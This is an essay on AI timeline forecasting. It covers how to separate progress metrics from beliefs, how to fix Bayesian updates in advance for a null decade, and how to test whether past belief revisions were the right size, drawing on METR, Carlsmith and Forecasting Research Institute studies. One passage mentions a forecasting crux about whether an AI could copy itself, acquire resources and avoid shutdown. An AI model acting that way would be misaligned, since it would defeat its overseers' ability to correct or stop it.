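A forecaster who wants to keep progress and belief apart should record them in separate columns. For belief, it is enough to write down the median and the chance by two or three fixed dates, always for the same milestone. For progress, a reasonable set would be:

- the computing power of the largest training run, and of the AI chips sold each year;
- two measures of capability from different organizations, such as METR's time horizon and an index that combines many benchmarks;
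- a measure of real work, such as the length of task that AI completes inside companies, or how much it speeds up their programmers.

Each capability series should track the best model from any developer, so that one company's release of a cheap model doesn't look like a slowdown in the field. Unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in early 2026 and then a return to the old rate, while the internal models that METR included show a steeper slope.

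How many new models does it take to show that a trend has changed? Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every four months and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the pace has just halved, to one doubling every eight months. A new best model comes out every two months. The measured horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, about what METR's interval for GPT-5 implies. If a model falls x doublings below the old trend, and a slowdown predicted d doublings below, the likelihood ratio in favor of a slowdown is

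exp(d × (x − d/2) / 0.5²)

This formula assumes that the scatter follows a bell curve and the errors are independent. The table gives the combined result if every new model falls exactly where it would under a slowdown.

| Months since the change | New models | Doublings below the old trend | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
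| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 5.8 | 59% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 43 | 91% |

The gap between the two trends widens with time, so the evidence grows from almost none after one model to a great deal after four. A smaller slowdown takes longer to detect. If the doubling time went from four months to five, a forecaster would need eight models, or sixteen months, to reach a likelihood ratio of at least 43.

Detecting a slowdown also takes more models when the test is noisier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, at which detecting the halved pace with the same confidence would take seven models instead of four. The estimate was this noisy because the test was running out of hard tasks. When that happens, new models can bunch together near the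 top of the scale and create a false slowdown, which testing more models will not correct. Correcting it takes a harder test, with some older models measured again on it.

The formula also limits how much one bad release should raise anyone's credence in a slowdown. Suppose the first model after two months has only half the horizon that the old trend predicted. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, and the credence in a slowdown rises from 20% to 37%. That is a large change, but a slowdown is still the less likely explanation. If the next model matches the old trend, the credence falls to 27%.

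Forecasters should be just as careful about updating on impressive releases. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote that this already looked much too low and guessed over 100 hours. Her new guess followed a single, very uncertain horizon reading, though she had other reasons too, including examples of AI agents writing whole browsers and compilers. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is much closer to her January guess than to her March one.

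## Fixing the size of the update before the decade begins

By January 2037 a forecaster will know whether the milestone arrived, and their reputation may depend on how people interpret its absence, so that is a bad time to start estimating how likely the absence was. If forecasters fix the size of the update in advance, they make that estimate at the start of the decade, when nobody knows which answer will be convenient.

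### Writing the update down

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the hypotheses and give each one a credence.
2. List the possible outcomes, including intermediate signs, so that exactly one of them will happen.
3. Write down the probability that each hypothesis gives to each outcome.
4. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the credence that would follow from every outcome, and check that these credences, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, average to today's credence.
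5. Publish the table with its date, the definition of the milestone and the name of whoever will judge it, or bet on it.

The check in step 4 catches errors that forecasters make when they choose their final credences by feel. Suppose a forecaster has a 50% credence in a fast view and gives the milestone a 57.5% chance of arriving. They plan to raise their credence in the fast view to 80% if the milestone arrives and lower it to 45% if it doesn't. The average of those two credences, weighted by the chance of each outcome, should equal the starting 50%. It is about 65%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, and it is better to find out which in 2026 than after the decade is over.

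### A null decade from 2027 to 2036

The milestone covers twenty named office occupations. It is reached on the first date when AI systems, released or not, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in all twenty, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Five judges, appointed in 2026, decide by June 2037 whether this happened before the end of 2036.

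A fast view gives the milestone a 90% chance of arriving by then, so it gives a null decade 10%. A slow view gives a null decade 75%. A forecaster with equal credence in the two calculates:

credence in the fast view after a null decade = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 12%

The likelihood ratio for a null decade is 0.10 / 0.75, which divides the odds on the fast view by 7.5. A forecaster who starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, ends at 1.2 to 1, or 55%. If the milestone does arrive, a forecaster who starts at 50% rises to 78%, and one who starts at 90% rises to 97%. For each forecaster, the average of the two possible final forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, equals the starting forecast.

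Most decisions depend more on when the milestone will arrive than on which view is right. Suppose each view implies a steady hazard rate, so that after a null decade it gives the next ten years the same chance as before. The evenly split forecaster's chance for the coming decade then falls from 57.5% to 33%. For the forecaster who started out very confident in the fast view, it falls from 83.5% to 60%, so that forecaster, reasoning correctly, would still think in 2037 that the milestone will probably arrive by the end of 2046.

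These two people could bet now by having one sell the other a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives between 2037 and 2046, with the sale cancelled if it arrives sooner. The ticket is worth $33 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, so both should be happy to trade at $45. Money changes hands only after a null decade, so each has a reason to think now about what they will believe then.

The next table changes one input at a time.

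| Change | Credence in the fast view after a null decade, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 55% |
| Fast view gives a null decade 5% | 6% | 38% |
| Fast view gives a null decade 20% | 21% | 71% |
| Slow view gives a null decade 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Slow view gives a null decade 95% | 10% | 49% |
| Both views include a 10% chance of an obstacle that rules out success | 20% | 69% |

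The size of the update depends most on the starting credence, and next on the small probability that the decade ends without the milestone even if the fast view is right. Raising that probability from 10% to 20% changes the update more than lowering the slow view's equivalent from 75% to 50%. People are also most likely to get this number wrong, because a forecaster who thinks of a view as "90% by 2036" has usually thought carefully about the 90% and barely about the 10%. An overlooked obstacle with a 10% chance of blocking the milestone would nearly double that 10%. Spending ten minutes listing ways the fast view could be right and the decade could still end without the milestone will probably improve the update more than spending an hour on the slow view.

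### A checkpoint in 2030

The main question takes ten years to answer, so the forecaster adds an intermediate sign, which is whether AI systems will meet the same standard in at least five of the twenty occupations by the end of 2030. The table gives invented probabilities for the five possible histories of the decade.

| What happens | Fast view | Slow view | Credence in the fast view, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
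|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone by the end of 2030 | 60% | 10% | 86% | 98% |
| Sign by 2030, milestone in 2031–2036 | 25% | 10% | 71% | 96% |
| No sign by 2030, milestone in 2031–2036 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Sign by 2030, null decade | 5% | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| No sign by 2030, null decade | 5% | 55% | 8% | 45% |

The last two rows are both null decades, and together they give the 12% and 55% calculated earlier. The checkpoint distinguishes a null decade that came close from one that never did.

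Its main benefit comes sooner. If 2030 ends with neither the milestone nor the sign, the evenly split forecaster should already be at 14%. If the sign has appeared without the milestone, they should still be at 50%, since both views gave that outcome 30%. People would probably get this second case wrong without a table. Some would lower their credence because four years had passed without the milestone, and others would raise it because of the five occupations, but on these numbers the two pieces of evidence cancel.

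Statisticians call this kind of calculation preposterior analysis. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* as a way to decide whether an experiment is worth its cost. Before collecting any data, the analyst works out what they would believe after each possible result, weights each belief by the probability of that result, and calculates how much better the resulting decisions would be.

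A simple measure of how informative an observation is likely to be is the average squared change in credence it should produce. For the evenly split forecaster, this is 0.069 for learning in 2030 only whether the milestone has arrived, and 0.089, or 30% more, for learning about the sign as well. Following the whole table to the end of 2036 gives 0.116. By this measure, the forecaster can therefore expect to learn about three quarters of what the decade will show by the end of its fourth year, if they track both the milestone and the sign.

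### Published forecast curves as commitments

Publishing a forecast curve sets the size of the update in advance, because the conditioning formula turns the curve into a new forecast for each date that passes without the event. A forecaster who finds the implied figure for 2037 absurd should change the curve now.

The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made in April and May 2026 can be read this way. Its median expert gave AGI an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. A null decade ends in 2036, a year with no published figure, so a reader has to guess the shape of the curve. A straight line from the start of 2027 to the 2039 figure puts 15% of the probability before 2037, while a curve that starts slowly might put 10% there. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines how such choices affected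 the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Chance that AGI arrives | Before the decade | After a null decade (15% before 2037) | After a null decade (10% before 2037) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| By 2065 | 60% | 53% | 56% |
| Before 2100 | 80% | 76% | 78% |

The median date would move from about 2057 to 2063 with the straight line, or to 2061 with the slower start. The chance of AGI in the coming decade would rise, from 15% for 2027 to 2036 to 20% for 2037 to 2046, because the expert thought AGI was more likely to arrive around 2045 than around 2030. If someone with this forecast says in 2037 that AGI now looks much less likely this century, they have either abandoned the forecast or learned something besides the null result.

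The panel's superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or who were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. Their two figures imply a 40% chance by 2047 but don't show how that chance is spread over the earlier years. If the chance of AGI before 2037 is 5%, a decade without it would lower the 40% to 37%. If the chance is 30%, the 40% would fall to 14%. A median date alone therefore does little to fix the size of the update, and forecasters who want to be held to one should also publish at least their 10%, 25% and 75% dates.

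Two features of the panel's question would complicate a verdict in 2037. AGI has to be commercially available, so a system that a company kept for itself wouldn't count. The forecasts are also about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey, so it may not exist in 2037. The Institute has also had to revise an earlier report because of an error involving a question framed around what panelists would say. A forecaster who borrows the panel's definition should name other judges.

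A null result on AGI would also leave open how large AI's impact will be. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where electricity is a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture one of the millennium (level 9). Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined average of 35%, well above the median expert's 20% for AGI by 2039. Some apparently expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

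Brendan Halstead's curve for the automated coder commits him to a much larger update. His group's model gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that he thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. If January 2030 passes without an automated coder, the model's figures imply a chance of about 67% by January 2035, and his imply 50%. Lowering each original figure by about ten points therefore reduced the forecast after a null result by about seventeen. He may well have intended that, but it is easy to miss without calculating the conditional probability.

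His two figures leave a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives after January 2035 or never, without dividing it between the two, so they don't determine what he should expect in 2037. He should expect the coder soon if nearly all of the 20% is for an arrival a few years late, but stop expecting it if nearly all is for "never". One more published figure, such as the chance of arrival by 2050, would settle this.

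The shortest forecasts can be tested much sooner, and a single null year would weaken them considerably without refuting them. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The straight-line version of the panel's curve gives AGI about a 1.5% chance by then. The two definitions differ, but consider an outsider who treats them as the same milestone and gives equal credence to the panel's curve and a 50% forecast, the middle of the group's range. If 2027 passes without the milestone, and without a deliberate slowdown, the outsider's credence in the short forecast should fall from 50% to 34%. Using the low and high ends of the range instead gives 40% and 26%.

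In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would find it "surprising to me but not shocking" to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He also called it a bad plan to have no fallback for a slower world. He fixed the size of his update in advance, but in words, and a number would be more useful. If his phrase means a 5% chance, and a slow view gives the same outcome 90%, someone who began evenly split between the two views should put 5% on his after seeing that outcome. If it means 25%, they should put 22% on his.

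### Foreseeable changes of mind

Some forecasters can already guess how they will feel about AI in 2037. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people should act on such guesses now. He had noticed that each impressive new model made people more worried about AI, even those who had fully expected AI to improve. If they knew the model was coming and would worry them, they should have been more worried beforehand.

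In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of developing the kind of advanced AI that could cause one at 65%. Together, these estimates imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. He was therefore predicting that, when he saw machines more capable than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he imagined the situation, he expected to be far more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

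Carlsmith does not think that people should be unable to predict the direction of an update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise. Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average, but that also limits how far a credence is likely to move. If a credence of p had more than a p/q chance of rising to q, those cases alone would bring the average above p. So

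chance of rising from p to q ≤ p / q

If a person updates consistently, their credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold. The philosopher David Thorstad put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.00002%. To hold that estimate consistently, he would have to be at least 99.99% sure that he will never see evidence that would raise it to 0.2%.

Null results mostly push credences down, and applying the same rule to the opposite claim gives a limit for falls:

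chance of falling from p to q ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q)

A forecaster who is 90% confident in the fast view can have at most a 22% chance of dropping to 55% or below. In the worked case, the chance is 16.5%. A forecaster who is 99% confident can have at most a 2% chance of ever dropping to 50%, so someone who can easily picture giving up the fast view in 2037 isn't 99% confident in it.

Suppose the evenly split forecaster in the worked case knows from experience that ten years of disappointment would lower their credence to 2%, not the 12% in the table, and trusts that reaction. The weighted average of 2% and the 78% that would follow a success is 46%, so that should be their credence today. If they don't trust the reaction, they should stay at 50% and plan not to let disappointment push them below 12%.

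Carlsmith admits that choosing between these is a matter of judgment. Someone afraid of flying knows the plane will feel more dangerous once they board, and shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. He generally trusts his later self more, since it will have seen more. A null decade may be an exception, because the later self will have seen the outcome but will also be embarrassed or triumphant about it.

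People should sometimes expect their beliefs to move away from what they think is true. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile ahead. The passengers should now put their chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise that estimate to 10%, even though they will probably live. They can consistently expect to become a little more worried, but it would be inconsistent to expect their estimate to jump to 50%.

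He also warns against taking the rule too literally. Someone might put the probability that a potato will be the next US president at 1 in 10⁵⁰, then change it to 1 in 10⁴⁰ a moment later. The first number was just noise, so the change doesn't mean they received extraordinary evidence. If an old estimate was simply too low, he thinks the person who made it should admit the mistake and move all the way to the right number, even if the old estimate implied that such a move was nearly impossible.

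That exception is necessary, but people can use it to excuse any large change. Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found the essay hard to follow, and one wondered whether it was more a personal reflection than an argument. The mathematical part is sound, but the practical part depends on people telling an honest "I was wrong before" from a reaction to the mood of the moment, and the essay offers little help with that. A written table helps more, because it shows which of the earlier numbers was wrong.

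Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that in April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt raised his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, though he added that his guesses were unstable on reflection. Under the rule, he should beforehand have given a rise this large at most about a 50% chance, and that much only if his credence would otherwise have dropped to zero. If it would otherwise have dropped to 10%, he should have given the rise about a 25% chance. One change of this size doesn't suggest a mistake, but several in a row in the same direction would.

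Frequent reversals are suspicious too. A credence of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and one of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is less than 0.5%. Someone who expects to swing between optimism and pessimism every few weeks should probably set their credence near the middle and leave it there until something new happens.

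*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) applies the idea to other people's changes of mind. Its charts show forecasters moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The author treats this history as evidence about where his or her own forecast will go next. This history can be evidence if the other forecasters know something the author doesn't. But if they were reacting to the same public releases, counting both the releases and the reactions would count the same evidence twice.

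Mowshowitz thinks many of the changes in November 2026 were of the kind Carlsmith describes, in which people were "fixing their failure to update previously." Anyone who had written down what they expected METR to find at Anthropic would have known how surprised to be.

### Choosing questions that would change minds

A checkpoint is useful only if people with rival views expect different results. The Institute's panel also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That question is now nearly useless as a checkpoint for 2030, because people with either a fast or a slow view would expect the answer to be yes by then. It looked like a good checkpoint in April 2026, since the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon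 of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the pace METR reported in November, a doubling every 110 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in about five months.

Surprising evidence can also fail to distinguish between the hypotheses people disagree about. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else, because that may need data from outside the laboratory. The speedup at Anthropic is about equally likely whether they are right or wrong, so it shouldn't change their minds on that point.

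He is right about the link between the two steps, but the report can still change the overall forecast. Suppose someone gives automated AI research in 2027 a 20% chance and, if it happens, gives broad superhuman ability a 30% chance of following within the year. Their overall forecast is 6%. If the report leads them to raise the first number to 60% and leave the second alone, the overall forecast triples to 18%. Writing the two steps as separate rows shows which one a piece of evidence affects.

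The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional trees, a method for finding informative questions. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and asks an expert which nearer event would most change their probability of it. The expert gives the chance of that event, and the chance of the final outcome with and without it. Each answer becomes a branch, and the interviewer then asks which event would matter most on that branch. The finished tree records in advance how much the expert's forecast would change if each event did or didn't happen, and shows which questions are worth asking first.

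McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their probability of extinction. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the average one from the trees was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That is encouraging, but only eight people made the estimates, and a question nine times as informative as the popular ones could still change a forecast very little.

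*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's study of why people disagree about AI risk. The Institute (2025) describes the project as an intensive exchange among 22 superforecasters and domain experts to find "crux" questions, whose answers would do the most to change their minds. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance. The two groups debated at length and looked together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts.

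Neither group moved far toward the other during the study. One of their best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one such question to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

Carlsmith's limit explains part of this. A skeptic at 0.12% whose beliefs are consistent has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 1.2% chance of reaching 10%, so no question is likely to move them far. The worried group, at 20%, could have moved further, but many versions of their view predict no clear warning by 2030, so a few years without one would lower their estimate only a little.

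The groups were also closer on other questions. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome would come. A decade of results can help settle a similar dispute about how soon an AI milestone will be reached. In the worked case, the two views differ by 65 percentage points on the decade's outcome, far more than the groups differed on any question in the study.

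Even forecasters with similar methods can disagree without knowing what evidence would settle it. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* asked Kokotajlo and Lifland which milestones would resolve the difference between their forecasts. The gap had not narrowed as the dates approached. Lifland disputed how best to measure it and agreed that it was somewhat concerning, but did not name a milestone. A tree of conditional forecasts from each of them would probably be more informative than another pair of median forecasts.

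Conditional forecasts are useful even when people misjudge the timing. The Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and they concluded that recent capabilities could multiply that risk by two to five. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025. They had already estimated how crossing it would affect the risk, so they did not need to make a new estimate.

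METR (2025) and the Institute tried something similar for AI research in a pilot survey. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, given several hypothetical developments. They ran the survey partly because people disagreed about how to interpret measurements of AI's research abilities. Fifteen months later, METR's report on Anthropic started the same kind of argument, and most of the people arguing had no earlier statement to refer back to.

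Kokotajlo's group checks *AI 2027* more loosely. It periodically measures how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and stretches the remaining dates to match. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The group has a rule for adjusting the dates to a measured pace, but not for choosing the measurements. In August 2026 it removed some expired predictions from the comparison and wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, where its error was largest. Both may be reasonable, but the original statement should include the measures and their weights.

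### When to depart from the plan

Ten years of AI research will produce evidence that nobody thought of in 2026. An update fixed in 2026 still applies, because it covers only the outcomes listed in advance. The forecaster gives any other evidence its own likelihood ratio and multiplies the two ratios.

Suppose that in 2034 researchers discover a training method that is three times as likely to exist if the fast view is right, however the decade turns out. The null decade takes the evenly split forecaster's odds from 1 to 1 down to 0.133 to 1, and the discovery brings them up to 0.4 to 1. The forecaster's credence in 2037 is therefore 29%, up from the 12% implied by the null decade alone. The original 12% is still useful because it shows that the discovery added 17 points, which lets readers ask whether a ratio of three was fair. The forecaster should estimate that ratio in 2034, before there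 is a failed forecast to excuse.

If the decade doesn't match the conditions in the statement, the forecaster needs a different row of the table. A long halt in training is the clearest case. It is best to write that row in advance, and next best to recalculate as soon as the halt begins. An arithmetic error is also a good reason to depart from the table, as is realizing that a number never represented what its author believed. A commenter on the Q1 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and a 25% chance by about mid-2028, but later wrote, after thinking more carefully, that these weren't quite accurate and the dates should be slightly later. It is much better to discover this before the evidence arrives, so a forecaster should set the table aside for a week and fill it in again before publishing.

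The hardest case is an outcome that every listed hypothesis made very unlikely. Bayes' rule will still divide the credence among them, but the list itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues faced this in November 2026, when the speedup at Anthropic came out far above what even their most aggressive model predicted. They first updated within the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the speedup, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI able to replace human researchers. Then they looked for faults in the model and compared it with several simpler methods, whose dates ran from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their final forecast was that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, without committing to February.

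Looking for faults was the right response. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model and reserves 10% for the possibility that something is wrong with it. Then a result occurs that had a 4% chance if the model is right and a 30% chance if it isn't. Confidence in the model falls to 55%, so its new forecast should get only about half the weight. Without the reserved 10%, the forecaster would have to either keep trusting the model completely or abandon it without a rule for when to do so.

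A null decade could produce the same situation for someone who had listed only fast views. If the chance of the decade ending without the milestone was 2% under one view and 5% under the other, the calculation would clearly favor the second, even though both had made that outcome unlikely. The forecaster should therefore set a threshold in advance, such as 5%, and reconsider the list if the outcome's overall probability was below it. In the worked case, the probability of a null decade is 42.5% for the evenly split forecaster and 16.5% for the confident one. Both are above 5%, so neither forecaster would have grounds to discard the table, and both should accept the figure they wrote down unless they have separate evidence for a different one.

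## Checking whether past updates were the right size

A forecaster who published a pre-set update in 2026 can check in 2037 whether they followed it. Most forecasters leave only a series of dated credences, which still allow a partial check because a rational forecaster's changes of mind must match, on average, the uncertainty they remove. Experiments on belief revision also help by showing which kinds of evidence people usually misjudge.

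### The belief-movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To prove this, let p be today's credence and q the next one. For one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

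(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

as multiplying out both sides confirms. The forecaster already knows p, and by the conservation of expected evidence the average value of q is p. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Adding up the steps extends the result to any period.

If credences tend to drift back toward 50%, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, and the forecaster keeps changing their mind without getting closer to an answer. If credences tend to drift away from 50%, movement is less than the fall in uncertainty, and the forecaster should have been more confident earlier.

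Suppose a credence falls from 50% to 10%. Uncertainty falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. If the credence changes in one step, the movement is 0.4², also 0.16. If it changes in ten equal steps of four percentage points, the movement is only 10 × 0.04², or 0.016.

This doesn't mean that the first forecaster was rational and the second wasn't. A single step from exactly 50% always passes, even if it is a drop to 1% or a rise to 80%, because 2p − 1 is zero. The ten small steps are what a rational forecaster would show if nothing happened. Suppose the credence is that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date, and each null year lowers it by four points. Those falls are rational only if the forecaster also saw some chance each year that the milestone would arrive, which would have raised the credence to 100%.

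| What happens in the ten years | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival, credence falls to 10% | 56% | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Arrival in one of the years | 44% | 0.43 on average | 0.25 |
| Average of the two | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the averages have to match, so anyone who applied the test to null runs alone would conclude that every forecaster who updated a little each year had moved too little.

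Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example where a politician wins unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If his chance of winning starts at 50% and the campaign lasts many days, then half the time an observer's credence rises to 100% in tiny steps, and its movement (the sum of the squared changes) is almost zero. They prove that no single series of credences has too little movement to come from a rational person.

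A single series of forecasts can move too much, but only extreme movement would be strong evidence of this. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a rational forecaster whose credence starts at 50% and ends in certainty, expected movement is 0.25, and a proven limit puts the chance of movement exceeding about 2.07 at no more than 5%. Exceeding 2.07 would take 52 changes of twenty percentage points each.

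The test becomes useful with many questions. Suppose a forecaster follows the pattern in the table on 100 milestones, and arrivals are spread over the years as expected. If 90 milestones fail to arrive, total movement is 5.7 and uncertainty falls by a total of 16.9, so the forecaster's initial credences were too high. If only 30 fail to arrive, movement is 30.6 and uncertainty falls by 22.3. In that case the forecaster was too skeptical, and credences that had sunk too low kept jumping to 100% when milestones arrived.

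Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard version of the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about fifteen questions like this one. Testing AI forecasts may take far more questions, because one advance in training methods could settle twenty benchmark questions, making them closer to one observation than to twenty.

The test also needs credences in a fixed claim, such as arrival by 2040. Augenblick and Rabin show that it can't be used to judge changes in an expected value unless we know something about the range of possible outcomes, because a rational person could make any series of changes if the possible values were spread widely enough. Median dates have the same problem, so shifts of several years in the AI Futures Project's medians don't by themselves show whether its forecasters overreacted.

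### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their credences moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error in the reported numbers probably doesn't explain the excess, because the errors would typically have to be about 13 points for a credence near 50%. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those with more excess movement in the first half of the year also tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71.

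Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the rational standard. Across five sports, they moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after the researchers removed very small trades. A baseball website's formula for each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little.

A calibration check can miss updates that are the wrong size. A person is calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Someone who considers only the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated even though their forecasts swing back and forth indefinitely. Someone forecasting AI who reacts to each new model as if it were the first could have the same fault.

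### Weak evidence and strong evidence

*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) summarizes early experiments on belief revision. In a typical design, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random, draws chips from it and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one. After eight red chips and four blue, the right answer is 97%.

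People changed their estimates in the right direction, but not by enough. Edwards estimated that they needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as they should have after one. At that rate, their answer in the example would be between 66% and 84%. He thought this happened mainly because people understood what each chip showed but combined the chips badly.

In the previous section's example, a decade of null results should lower a 50% credence in the fast view to 12%. A forecaster as conservative as Edwards's subjects would lower it only to between 27% and 40%.

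One null year is much weaker evidence. If both views imply steady hazard rates, a null year has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and lowers a 50% credence to 45%. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism shrank as each observation became less informative, but the early experiments rarely used very weak evidence. A later survey of 21 papers on such experiments found that all of them used only evidence strong enough to move a 50% credence to at least 60% or at most 40%.

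Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) filled that gap in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with known proportions of diamonds and spades. Each participant saw one card and gave the probability that the computer had picked each deck. The researchers varied the proportions to produce sixteen strengths of evidence.

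People underreacted to strong evidence, as in the older studies, but overreacted to weak evidence. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The switch came at evidence that should move a 50% credence to 64% or 36%. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, this formula fits their answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

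The table applies the formula to two null decades, starting from a 50% credence in the fast view.

| Evidence | Correct credence after ten years | Ten yearly updates by the formula | One update at the end by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null decade has a 10% chance on the fast view and 75% on the slow view | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| Success has a 10% chance each year on the fast view and none on the slow view | 26% | 17% | 29% |

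Forecasters who see the same evidence could therefore misjudge its strength in either direction. Reacting to every quiet year could make them too skeptical, and ignoring the question until 2037 could leave them not skeptical enough.

The 18% may still be too low. Participants gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card carrying the same information, which fits Edwards's explanation. A forecaster reviewing ten years of null results together might underweight them too. But participants' errors shrank over twelve rounds of practice. They also knew the proportions in each deck, whereas an AI forecaster has to guess the likelihood ratio. A bad guess could easily distort the forecast more than these biases do.

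The participants also misjudged which evidence was worth buying. Most paid for at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few of the strongest cards. Forecasters who study every model release but never set up a good checkpoint for 2030 may be making the same mistake.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern where real money was at stake. In sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 stock index, prices moved too much early on, when news revealed little about the outcome, and mostly too little near the end. For the options, the switch happened about ten trading days before expiry. The early and late errors partly cancelled out, which helps explain why the Betfair prices looked almost rational on average.

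### Forecasters who revise in small steps

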